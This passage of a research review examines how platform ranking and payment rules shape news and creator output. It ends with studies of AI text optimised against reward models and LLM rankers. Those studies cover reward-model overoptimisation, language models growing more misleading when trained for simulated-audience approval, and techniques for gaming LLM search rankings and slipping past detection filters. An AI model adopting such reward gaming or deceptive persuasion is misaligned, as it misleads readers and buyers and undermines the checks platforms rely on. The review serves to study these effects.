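The evidence is still limited. The effect was smaller over four weeks than over three, and the study doesn't measure longer periods. Shen calculates standard errors by treating each newspaper's posts as one related cluster, a method that can be unreliable with only eleven newspapers. The study also doesn't compare Facebook with another platform. The use of partisan phrases depends heavily on the news, so new political stories in late July could have changed the relationship between print and online wording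 even if editors made no decisions about Facebook.

### How much slant to blame on the algorithm

The announcement study doesn't show how much slant newspapers would add online under a completely different ranker. Shen estimates this with a separate model, and that estimate depends much more on assumptions.

In the model, an outlet starts with the print version of a story and can either leave its slant alone or push it left or right, which carries some penalty. The ranking algorithm then determines which posts users see, and users decide whether to engage with them. Users prefer posts that match their own politics, but they also respond to surprises, such as an unusually conservative post from the New York Times. Shen's estimates imply that outlets add slant to get views and don't put significant weight on comments or shares.

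Shen then simulates what outlets would do if the ranker worked differently. About 90% of the added slant disappears when the ranker no longer gives slant any weight of its own, and about 16% when it only stops favouring posts that users are likely to engage with. Both percentages exclude the slant that would remain at random in the model even if users didn't care about politics and it didn't affect the ranking, so they are not shares of all the partisan language in online news.

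The model uses the print headline as the version an outlet would publish without the algorithm. It divides users into three political types, based on the slant of posts that attracted engagement, and assumes that each outlet responds to the market as a whole without tracking particular rivals. The most important assumption is that views reflect the ranker's choices, while engagement per view reflects users' choices. If major political stories contain more partisan phrases and also get more views because they are important, the results may wrongly suggest that the ranker favours slant.

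Shen also reports that the ranker roughly tripled the reward for slant compared with users' own preferences. The model's equations don't seem to support this. A post's score includes ζ log(1 + e^*W*), where *W* is the user's benefit from engaging with the post and ζ, about 2.2, is the weight on engagement. For small increases in *W*, this term rises per unit of *W* by ζ times the chance that the user engages. In Shen's data, only about 0.5% of views of news posts led to a comment or share, so the term rises by about 0.01 per unit, while tripling the reward would require a rise of about 2.

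That leaves the ranker's direct weights on slant, which are roughly 75% to 85% of the weights users themselves place on it. The 90% figure comes from removing the ranker's weights, so it depends on whether they represent a preference built into Facebook's algorithm, not on the tripling.

### Which news sites lost visitors

*Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) measures how many visitors publishers lost after Facebook's feed changes of December 2017 and January 2018. It uses browsing data from a panel of more than two million people in the US to count visits to 136 news sites from Facebook and Twitter. Twitter made no comparable change at the time, so it serves as the control.

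The ranges in the table come from the paper's standard errors. The last row is a test on a false date, where the true effect should be close to zero.

| Change | Estimated effect on visits from Facebook | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Less engagement bait, December 2017 | 14% fall | 27% fall to 1% rise |
| More friends and family, early 2018 | 4% fall | 19% fall to 14% rise |
| False change, November 2017 | 20% fall | 39% fall to 6% rise |

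The 14% fall is statistically significant only at the 10% level. (The paper gives 24% in one place, but this is an arithmetic slip, since 1 − 0.86 is 0.14.) The false change produced a larger estimate than the real one. Chiou and Tucker are reassured that this larger estimate isn't significant, but the test has only two months of data. Visits from Facebook may already have been falling relative to visits from Twitter. On the other hand, Facebook made the change on December 18th, and the monthly data count all of December as after it, which could hide part of the effect.

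The losses were concentrated among the newest quarter of sites, whose visits from Facebook fell by about 37%. This would make sense if newer sites relied more on engagement bait to build an audience, but Chiou and Tucker didn't measure how much bait each site used.

Sites that were good at search engine optimisation seem to have recovered by January, while the others showed no recovery. This is the study's closest evidence that publishers responded. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the more skilled sites either replaced engagement bait with something equally effective or found new ways to game the feed. The two would affect readers very differently, but visit counts don't show which happened.

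The number of times people ended their online session from Facebook also fell by about 20% relative to Twitter after the engagement bait change. Chiou and Tucker see this as a sign that users liked the new feed better. However, the estimate is based on only 12 observations, one per platform per month.

### What publishers said about 2018

Publishers described the friends-and-family change as far more damaging than Chiou and Tucker's estimate suggests. The digital publisher LittleThings closed in 2018 and blamed the new feed. In Britain, most publishers told the competition regulator they were concerned about unexplained algorithm changes, and gave this one as an example. *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution* (Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe, 2021) cites similar accounts that Australian companies gave their regulator. Seven West Media reported that traffic to some of its websites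 fell by about 40% between June 2017 and April 2018, and the public broadcaster SBS reported a marked drop in reach.

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal research in which Facebook staff found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because of the change to the feed. This testimony bears much more directly on what producers make than a count of lost visitors does, and the people who write the posts know best why they changed them. But there was no control group, and a party that has become more negative may find it convenient to blame an algorithm.

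Chiou and Tucker's results may differ from the referral data partly because their estimate is imprecise. They found no detectable effect, but their range includes a fall of 19%, which would be serious for a publisher that depended on Facebook. They also had only two months of data after the change. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) cites evidence that Facebook introduced the change gradually over the first few months of 2018, so some of the effect may have come later.

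The losses varied by type of outlet. Bailo and colleagues studied 32 Australian news outlets and found that Facebook's share of traffic to social news sites, such as BuzzFeed Australia and Junkee, fell from almost 40% to 20% around the time of the change. If their other traffic stayed the same, these sites lost more than 60% of their visitors from Facebook and about a quarter of all their visitors. Print publishers got only about 10% of their traffic from Facebook, so losing half of it would have reduced their visitors by about 5%. Outlets that were mainly online but less focused on social media had no clear decline.

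Some publishers gained from Facebook's 2018 change. Shaw finds that it moved engagement from reliable mainstream outlets to unreliable ones, while the Australian public broadcasters got more reactions, comments and shares afterwards. Publishers that gained had little reason to complain to a regulator, so testimony to regulators probably overrepresents those that lost.

A publisher that relied on engagement bait and saw its traffic collapse that winter could also easily have blamed the wrong change. Facebook demoted bait only six weeks before it began promoting posts from friends and family, and the earlier change got much less press attention. Seven West's figures cover both changes and the six months before them.

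The decline had also started earlier. Reactions to Australian news posts peaked in April 2015 at about twice their early 2017 level, and Bailo and colleagues found no sudden collapse in 2018. They link the longer decline to users' changing habits as well as to Facebook's decisions. Companies that depended on Facebook may already have been in trouble, and the new feed may have been the last of several causes.

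Australian publishers responded in different ways. The Herald Sun and the Daily Mail posted less in 2018 and more in 2019. The women's site Mamamia adjusted its posting over two years and then cut it considerably in 2020, which fits its owner's statements about moving away from Facebook. The Guardian made no dramatic change. Google's share of traffic rose for every type of outlet, and some publishers put more work into search. Bailo and colleagues stress that they can't tell from their data which of these changes the algorithm caused.

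### Less reach, but just as many posts

The longer decline from 2021 shows more clearly what happens when a platform shows people less news. Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 US news organisations between 2016 and early 2025. They compared these with posts from 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

Average reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to the other pages rose by about the same percentage. Two of the steepest falls came around the time Facebook reduced political content worldwide in 2022 and limited it further in 2023. But news organisations kept posting at a fairly steady rate, and the number of posts they made each week did not correlate significantly with the number of reactions they got.

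Reactions are only an indirect measure of reach, but Shen's data on views suggest that people saw less news, rather than seeing as much as before and reacting to it less. Among a group of large media outlets and political influencers, news fell from 61% of views between April 2017 and April 2022 to 34% between May 2022 and the end of 2024, while its share of posts fell much less, from 64% to 57%. *How Facebook's Algorithmic Tweaks Affected Engagement with News URLs over Time* (Bruns, 2026) summarises similar findings by Giglietto, in which views per share changed with Facebook's interventions while users' click rates stayed broadly flat.

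Publishers didn't post less when each post brought them much less attention, perhaps because posting a link to an existing article costs so little that it can be worthwhile even for a small audience. Cutting back on reporting would save more money, but we can't tell from a count of Facebook posts whether newspapers did that. The 40 organisations are large and national, so smaller publishers that depended more on Facebook may have responded differently.

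Counting posts can also miss changes in their content. Shen found that newspapers posted as often as before around the July 2022 announcement but changed the wording of their headlines. The German newspapers had changed which stories they put on Facebook. An editor can make either change in a day, and none of these studies measures slower decisions about how many reporters to employ or what to investigate.

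Average reactions to news posts rose from 633 to 1,193 around the time of Facebook's reversal in January 2025, although Donald Trump's return to office may explain part of the increase. The gains went to low- and medium-quality outlets, not the highest-quality ones. The reversal could also test whether editors had stopped rewriting political headlines because Facebook no longer rewarded it. If that was the reason, they should have started again in 2025, and their posts should have become less like their print editions. Shen's data end in December 2024, so they can't be used to check this.

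## How individual creators respond to attention and payment rules

Facebook changed its feed for every newspaper at once, so researchers had to find a control group afterwards. A platform with millions of individual creators can instead choose some at random, give them more attention and see what they post. Researchers have also studied changes in how YouTube pays creators, which affected only some videos.

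### More attention, more posts

Behance is Adobe's art-sharing network. Its curators feature about 50 projects a day on the site, and Behance notifies each featured artist's followers. For *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, Huang and Narayanan (2020) worked with the curators in August and September 2015. From the artists whose work the curators had already approved, they randomly chose 329 to feature during those weeks and another 329 to hold back until later. The artists didn't know about the experiment.

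Featured artists got 43% more views in the first week and still got 25% more in the fourth. They posted about twice as many projects as usual in the first week, but being featured had no statistically significant effect on posting after that.

Some artists may have responded to the attention by uploading work they had already finished. Huang and Narayanan could partly check this because 138 of the artists had linked their accounts to Adobe's design software. These artists spent 28% more time in the software in the first week, though the increase was significant only at the 10% level. Artists probably did make something new, but posts doubled while software time rose much less, so they may also have uploaded finished work.

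Being featured is a public honour as well as a source of views, so platforms can isolate the effect of attention better by raising creators' ranking without telling them. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) reports that an Asian short-video platform did this for two weeks in spring 2022 for randomly chosen creators with fewer than 1,000 followers. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes a larger test on Twitter, which multiplied the ranking scores of 1.6 million users' tweets by 16 for two weeks in September 2021 and used 3.2 million other users as the control.

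| Platform | Extra attention | Extra output | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behance | 43% more views | About 100% more projects | First week after the feature |
| Short-video platform | 266% more exposure | 5.9% more videos | Two-week experiment |
| Twitter | 170% more engagement | 1.7% more tweets | Two weeks after the boost ended |

The responses vary widely and are not proportional to the attention creators received. Behance's artists were a select group who received a visible honour, while most people on the other two platforms could not tell that anything had changed. The Twitter figure also measures only the effect that remained after the boost ended.

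The Twitter average is also misleading. Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, replies and retweets, compared with 269 in the control group, but the median was 8 in both groups. Most of the extra engagement must have gone to a small minority, so it isn't surprising that most users didn't noticeably change their behaviour. Dividing the extra tweets by the extra engagement gives about 1.5 tweets per 1,000 likes, replies or retweets, while Mummalaneni and colleagues' preferred method, which estimates a separate response for each kind of user, gives an average of 42. The gap could arise if the accounts that gained the most engagement cared least about each additional like.

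A much larger burst of attention may have a longer effect. Srinivasan (2023) finds that people on Reddit and TikTok more than double their rate of posting for a month after one of their posts goes viral. But virality isn't randomly assigned, so these people might have posted more anyway, perhaps because they had found a good subject.

Viewers also don't necessarily want more posts. Hu, Huang and Zhang found no loss of quality when small creators made more videos, but those creators' videos were less popular to begin with. Viewers watched at least 90% of the video in 16% of views for small creators, compared with 36% for others. In a separate experiment with 13.6 million viewers, the platform stopped recommending half of small creators' videos, and average watch time rose by 0.33%. The most active viewers, however, watched slightly less and from fewer categories. They made up less than 2%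 of viewers but accounted for nearly half of all views. Small creators seem to provide variety that matters mainly to these viewers.

### Encouragement and intimidation

Followers can also encourage creators directly, as on another video platform where they could send a creator a message asking for more videos. In September 2018, the platform delivered these messages to some randomly chosen creators and withheld them from others. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Social Nudges on User-Generated Content for Social Network Platforms*, studied the 993,676 creators involved. Creators who could receive messages uploaded 13% more videos than the others on the day of the first message, 5% more the next day and 3% more the day after, which adds up to about a fifth of one day's normal output. Video quality didn't change, and the effect was nearly twice as large when the creator also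 followed the sender.

Recognition doesn't always lead people to contribute more. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Restivo and van de Rijt in which peer recognition increased contributions to Wikipedia only among the most productive 1% of contributors. Another experiment, by Gallus and colleagues, found no effect on a crowdsourcing platform for NASA employees.

The videos that creators are shown also affect how much they produce. In January 2021, a video platform removed a random 15% of its most popular creators from some users' recommendations. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* that those users watched 1.3% less but uploaded 2.7% more. Their own videos were no more popular than before, so greater popularity doesn't explain the extra uploads. The researchers suggest that seeing many popular creators discourages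 users from competing with them. Users who watched less also had more time to make videos, and the experiment can't easily separate the two explanations.

Smaller creators may not benefit if stars leave the platform. Hu, Huang and Zhang cite a study by Foerderer and colleagues in which a star creator's departure reduced other creators' contributions by 17% to 20%. The results may differ because hiding a star from some users leaves the platform's audience largely intact, whereas a star who leaves may take viewers along.

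### Do likes teach people to be angry?

These experiments mostly measure how much people post. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied whether feedback changes what people post, using two observational studies of Twitter, with 7,331 users and 12.7 million tweets, and two experiments with 240 participants.

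In the Twitter data, users who got more positive feedback for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. This fits reinforcement learning, in which people repeat behaviour that has been rewarded. But a political scandal could produce a similar pattern without any learning, by attracting likes to angry tweets one day and giving people more to be angry about the next. The experiments also found that positive feedback increased outrage, and they are better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the feedback. The observational studies add evidence that the same pattern occurs when people use Twitter in their own time.

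According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, users were more likely to express outrage if their friends or followers did, and users in politically moderate networks were especially sensitive to likes and shares. This may be because people in angrier networks had less left to learn from that feedback.

None of this tests a ranking algorithm directly. The likely chain is that a ranker shows angry tweets to more people, the larger audience gives them more likes, and the users who wrote them learn to write more. The audit by Milli and colleagues supports the first step, since it found angrier tweets in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one. The work of Brady and colleagues supports the last step. Twitter's boost experiment could have tested the whole chain, but Mummalaneni and colleagues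 counted tweets without measuring their tone.

Rewards don't always lead people to repeat themselves. In *Novelty in Content Creation*, Huang, Kaul and Narayanan used image recognition to test whether artists on a social network copied their own successes. After receiving an award, artists made work that was more novel, compared with both the winning piece and their earlier work. Artists may value originality more than people arguing about politics do. An award for a whole project also gives artists less information about what to repeat than a sudden jump in likes gives the writer of an angry tweet.

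### YouTube's ten-minute trick

For years, YouTube allowed mid-roll advertisements, which interrupt a video, only in videos of at least ten minutes. Creators therefore had a reason to stretch a nine-minute video to ten, a practice known as the ten-minute trick. The longer video qualified whether the extra minute was useful or just padding. YouTube lowered the threshold to eight minutes in July 2020, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Turns On Post-Roll Ads By Default On All 10-Minute, Monetizing Videos* (2021).

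The rule also affected what the videos were about. In *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, Kerkhof (2024) studied more than 15,000 German YouTubers and a million videos, using the threshold and YouTube's November 2015 launch of a new tool for placing ad breaks. The opportunity to show more ads led creators to reduce the share of their videos on mainstream subjects by about 20 percentage points and make more niche content.

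Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers dislike advertisements, so each one drives some of them away. Suppose a creator would get 1,000 viewers for a mainstream video with one advertisement and 700 for a niche video. If the creator can show only one advertisement, the mainstream video earns more. With a second, 60% of the mainstream viewers might switch to a similar video by someone else, leaving 400 viewers and 800 ad views. Niche viewers have fewer alternatives. If only 10% of them leave, the remaining 630 provide 1,260 ad views, and the niche video earns more.

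Specialised producers had the same advantage in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, where less direct competition let them keep a profit. Here, though, the advantage came from a payment rule. The rule increased variety without requiring the platform to identify neglected audiences, unlike most rules that researchers have proposed. It is less clear whether viewers were better off, because they got more varied videos but also more interruptions.

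### Children's channels after 2019

In 2019, YouTube settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over children's privacy. In January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos made for children, which made them less valuable to advertisers. *COPPAcalypse* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared children's channels with other channels before and after the change, using a sample of 5,066 top American YouTube channels.

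| Outcome for children's channels | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Videos uploaded | 13% fall |
| Share of content that was original | 11% fall |
| Manual captioning | 27% fall |
| Viewers' ratings | 10% fall |
| Views | 20% fall |

Together, the first two rows imply that these channels made roughly 23% fewer original videos. Creators also moved towards content for general audiences, and both uploads and views became more concentrated among the largest children's channels. Quantity, quality and variety all changed in this study, unlike in the attention experiments, probably because the loss of income was lasting and creators had months to adjust.

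However, *COPPAcalypse* notes that YouTube also limited features such as subscriber notifications and playlists for children's videos. Creators may have produced less because each view paid less, because their videos were harder to find, or both. The pandemic began soon afterwards and could have changed demand for children's videos differently from demand for other videos. If some viewers moved from children's channels to the channels in the control group, the comparison would exaggerate the fall in views.

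The move towards general audiences may also be partly a change in how creators label their videos. As Collins explains in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy*, YouTube had to let channel owners identify their own child-directed content. A creator could keep the personalised advertisements by making a different video or by labelling the same one differently. The second option is a form of gaming and carries a legal risk. Mondaq's *FTC Puts Content Creators on Notice* describes a later $10 million settlement with Disney over allegations that it had failed to label children's videos correctly.

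### How creators guess at the rules

YouTube creators could look up the ten-minute threshold, but they have to guess at most ranking rules. Cotter (2019), in *Playing the visibility game*, analysed online discussions among Instagram influencers, who treated pursuing an audience as a game with rules built into the algorithm. They worked out these rules partly by sharing what they had noticed. They also drew on beliefs their community already held about being authentic and running a business, so two influencers with the same information could reach different conclusions about how to play.

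Creators have difficulty testing such theories alone. If posts averaged eight likes and varied only as much as random counts would, a creator would need about 54 posts with a change and 54 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in likes. Likes on real posts vary much more, and the ranker may change before the test is finished. Twitter's experiment suggests that creators can learn little from their own results, since a typical user could have had their ranking score multiplied by 16 for two weeks without seeing an obvious difference.

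Creators' theories about ranking can affect what they make even if the theories are wrong. If enough people believe that a platform favours short videos, they will make more of them, and some will succeed and appear to prove the theory. Cotter drew on what influencers told one another, which is good evidence of their beliefs but can't show how much those beliefs changed their posts.

### When everyone responds, and when some quit

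The attention experiments may be of little use for predicting what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that if Twitter had multiplied every tweet's score by 16, the order would have stayed the same and nobody would have gained attention. The experiment worked because it boosted only about 0.8% of active users. On a larger scale, a ranker mostly moves attention from some creators to others, so total output rises only if those who gain attention respond more than those who lose it.

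The evidence on who responds most is mixed. On Behance, the effect on posting was largest among artists with fewer past appreciations (the site's likes), which suggests that moving attention to lesser-known creators would increase total output. But among the short-video platform's small creators, the more popular ones responded more. A platform that gives some creators more attention has to take it from others, but it can pay every creator more at once, as YouTube in effect did when it lowered its threshold for mid-roll advertisements.

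Studies can also mislead by leaving out creators who quit. Suppose 100 creators each make 10 videos a month. After a rule change, 20 of them quit and the other 80 make 11 each. A study that followed only active creators would report a 10% increase in videos per creator, although the total had fallen from 1,000 to 880. Mummalaneni and colleagues avoid this by keeping everyone in the comparison, including users who stopped tweeting after the boost. But users joined the experiment only if they tweeted during it, so it excluded people who had already given up on finding an audience. Studies of top channels and of influencers' discussions also leave out most of the people who tried and stopped.

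## Tests of AI text optimised against rankers and evaluation models

A creator who learns from likes may need more than a hundred posts to test one theory about a platform. A producer with a language model and something to score its output can test thousands of versions before publishing any of them. The usual procedure is:

1. A language model writes several versions of a text.
2. A ranker or evaluation model scores them.
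3. The producer keeps the best version, or trains the language model to write more like it.
4. The producer starts again with the new text or the new model.

Best-of-*n* sampling chooses the best of *n* versions and leaves the language model unchanged. The alternative is to train the model on versions that scored well, as in RLRF, the earlier experiment in which a model learned from a ranker's choices.

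### When a higher score stops meaning better text

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a score can rise before quality starts to fall. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as a text's true quality. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on its comparisons of pairs of texts, then optimised text against these imperfect copies, called proxies.

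For best-of-*n* sampling, they found that true quality, measured relative to the original model's average text, followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far the chosen texts are from what the original model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, this divergence equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The coefficient α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly it later falls.

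If α is 1 and β is 0.1, quality peaks at *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10, where the chosen text is no better than one picked at random. The proxy's score rises throughout. However, *d* grows very slowly with the number of texts, as the table shows for two values of β.

| Texts to choose from | *d* | True quality, β = 0.1 | True quality, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
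| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 texts, so the last row of the table assumes far more texts than they tested or any producer could try. With β at 0.2, though, quality peaks at about 1,400 texts, which a producer could easily try. The table's values are illustrative, but in the experiments, optimising against proxies trained on more data produced better text and less over-optimisation.

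Random error explains part of the gap between score and quality. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and the two are normally distributed and vary equally. Texts that score 4 points above the mean will then average only 2 points above the mean in true quality, because error accounts for half of their lead. This kind of error slows the rise in quality but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so their proxies must have had other faults too, perhaps because heavy optimisation produced unusual texts that the proxies had not been trained to score.

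Training a model instead of sampling from it leads to a similar rise and fall, at larger values of *d*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation even in models trained directly on pairs of better and worse texts, without a separate reward model. Correcting for text length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

Training a proxy on more data improves the results of optimising against it, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of true quality. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers to each question. The best true quality they could reach with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were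 exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the amount of optimisation should depend on the amount of data. A producer who stops too early misses some improvement, but too much optimisation begins to exploit the proxy's mistakes. A platform's ranker is therefore easier to game if it was trained on little feedback. Both studies treat one model's evaluations as the truth, and real readers may disagree with them.

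### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has tried this kind of optimisation on real users. It offers Facebook advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their own text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), all current or former Meta employees, describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* how they trained the tool's language model on past clicks.

Many advertisers had already run the same advertisement with several texts, which produced about 7 million pairs that differed only in wording. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click-through rate, and then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored higher.

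The reward model picked the better text in only about 57% of new pairs. After some training, the scores it gave were still rising, but the advertisements became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers attributed this to over-optimisation. They used a second reward model and a small set of human ratings to choose which saved version of the language model to release. They also had to penalise length because the language model tended to write longer and longer text.

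The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 US advertisers. Half got the new model, and the rest got one that Meta had trained to imitate a curated set of advertisements. The new model raised click-through rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 13%. A simpler comparison of total clicks and views in each group gave a difference of about 13%.

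Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their text, though not more advertisements. The tool therefore gave Facebook more versions to choose from, as well as changing their wording.

This is good evidence that training against an imperfect score can change what real people do, at least if someone watches for over-optimisation. But Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to measure reliably. A clearer description or a misleading promise could raise clicks, and they don't report whether the advertisements were accurate or what people did after clicking. They also compared two AI models, so their results don't show that AI text beats what advertisers would have written.

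### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured honesty as well as success. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, with 8 billion parameters each, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, each of whom chose between two messages.

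El and Zou trained the writing models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. To measure success, they counted how often a trained model's message beat one from the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement. To measure honesty, they had GPT-4o compare each message with its source. The table shows the results for text feedback.

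| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The percentage is so large because false information was rare to begin with. The number of posts containing it rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's posts became more accurate with training.

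Two of the other comparisons in the paper's summary combine results from different experiments. One pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from text feedback. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The other, on elections, pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

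Deception also seems to have been more a side effect of the training than the reason it worked. The extra false posts made up about 3% of Qwen's output on social media. Even if each one had turned a 50% chance of winning into a certain win, they would have added only about 1.6 percentage points to the win rate, which rose by 7.5 points. The published examples are mostly small inventions, such as a "silicone" watch case when the product description mentioned no material. A model that learns to sound specific could easily start making up such details.

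A simulated audience can't look up a claim, remember an earlier lie or return a disappointing product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish false information in ways their simulation doesn't capture. They also point out that a language model may simply prefer text in its own style.

The researchers tested one result on people, who chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated figure. The persuasion therefore carried over to people in the sales task, but the participants weren't spending their own money, and the researchers didn't repeat the test for elections or social media.

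The increase in dishonesty was less consistent. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Training again made the models more successful. On average, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric increased, but election disinformation hardly changed and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels in 88 of 100 examples, but that sample is too small to confirm rates of a few per cent.

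The experiments show that training a model for an audience's approval can make it less honest, even when it is instructed to stay truthful. They don't show that deception always increases with success.

### Rewriting pages for AI answers

Producers can apply the same methods to generative search. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means editing content so that AI answers show, rank or cite it more prominently. *GEO* (2023), which introduced the term, reported that rewriting a page could raise its visibility by up to 40%, and that citations, quotations and statistics were among the most useful additions.

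*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies and explains the 40% gain reported in *GEO*. That study gave a language model the top five Google results for a question, with one of them rewritten, and measured each page's share of the answer, counting earlier passages more heavily. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Repeating keywords, an old tactic for raising search rankings, reduced it to 17.7%.

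The rewritten page was always one of the five pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search engine would have found it. The experiment also didn't measure clicks. The pages' shares of visibility always add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose, as in Dekel and colleagues' model of competition for citations. When the edit was to cite sources, the fifth-ranked page's visibility more than doubled and the first-ranked page's fell by 30%.

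Martinez concludes that editing a page can change how an AI answer uses it after a search retrieves it. None of the reviewed techniques had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether a search retrieved the page or on what readers did afterwards.

### What gets past a filter

A platform can try to detect these edits and ignore them. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods on 729 items, mostly products, in lists of up to ten. They changed one item's description at a time and asked language models to rank the list. They measured the gain as the number of places the item rose divided by the largest possible rise, so moving from last to first counts as 1.

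They also tested two filters. One was a list of promotional words and phrases. The other was a language model that judged whether a description contained material meant to influence a ranking rather than inform a buyer. If a filter flagged an edit, the item went back to its original text and gained nothing.

| Type of edit | Average gain | Items ranked first | Edits the AI judge flagged | Gain left after both filters |
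|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9% | 6% | 0 |
| Added strings, found using the ranker's internal workings | 0.013–0.031 | 10–17% | 55–100% | None |
| Added sales text, written in one attempt | 0.053 | 15% | 15% | 0.030 |
| Added text, refined by querying the ranker | 0.177–0.179 | 30–32% | 22–60% | 0.054–0.081 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 0.125 | 31% | 31% | 0.015 |
| Rewrite with added quotations | 0.105 | 23% | 76% | 0.007 |
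| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.083 | 18% | 10% | 0.043 |

In this test, querying the ranker was more useful than having access to its internal workings. The strings in the second row were optimised against the same ranker under different instructions, and they might have gained more under matching instructions. The rewrites in the table did better than the strings, even though the language model that wrote them had no access to the ranker. The most effective method, which tried many additions and kept those that ranked well, moved an item up by only about 1.6 places in a list of ten.

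The filters worked best against crude edits. The AI judge caught few of the authoritative rewrites, and most of those it caught hadn't helped the item. Combining the filters removed much more of the gain, but it also flagged about 10% of the original descriptions. In one collection of products, a threshold chosen using the other collections flagged 43% of the originals. A platform that relied on such a filter could penalise many sellers who hadn't optimised their descriptions.

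These results may also overstate how well filters would work in practice, because nobody in the study optimised text against the AI judge. A producer who knew about the filter could include it in the score and repeat the procedure. Nimase and colleagues did not have people rate the text, so the study measures gains in rank, not whether buyers were better or worse informed.

### From simulations to live pages

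Reported gains depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Nimase and colleagues scored the same set of edited texts with two evaluation programs. The average gain was 0.25 with the program released with the method and 0.05 with their own.

This makes it hard to interpret much larger effects reported elsewhere. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, moved the last of ten products to first place about 80% of the time in simulated product searches. Their method, CORE, used feedback from the language model it was trying to influence. The models they tested also mostly kept the products in the order they received them, whereas Nimase and colleagues shuffled the order ten times to remove its influence.

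In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CORE and four other methods on pages they had published online. The group includes three of CORE's four developers. They invented 80 brands and made six pages for each, one original and five rewritten. The products had the same specifications, and their prices differed only slightly. The researchers then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking.

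CORE's page came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Part of the effect therefore persists when current AI systems read live pages. But the systems didn't have to find the pages themselves, and the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to revise the CORE pages that weren't coming first.

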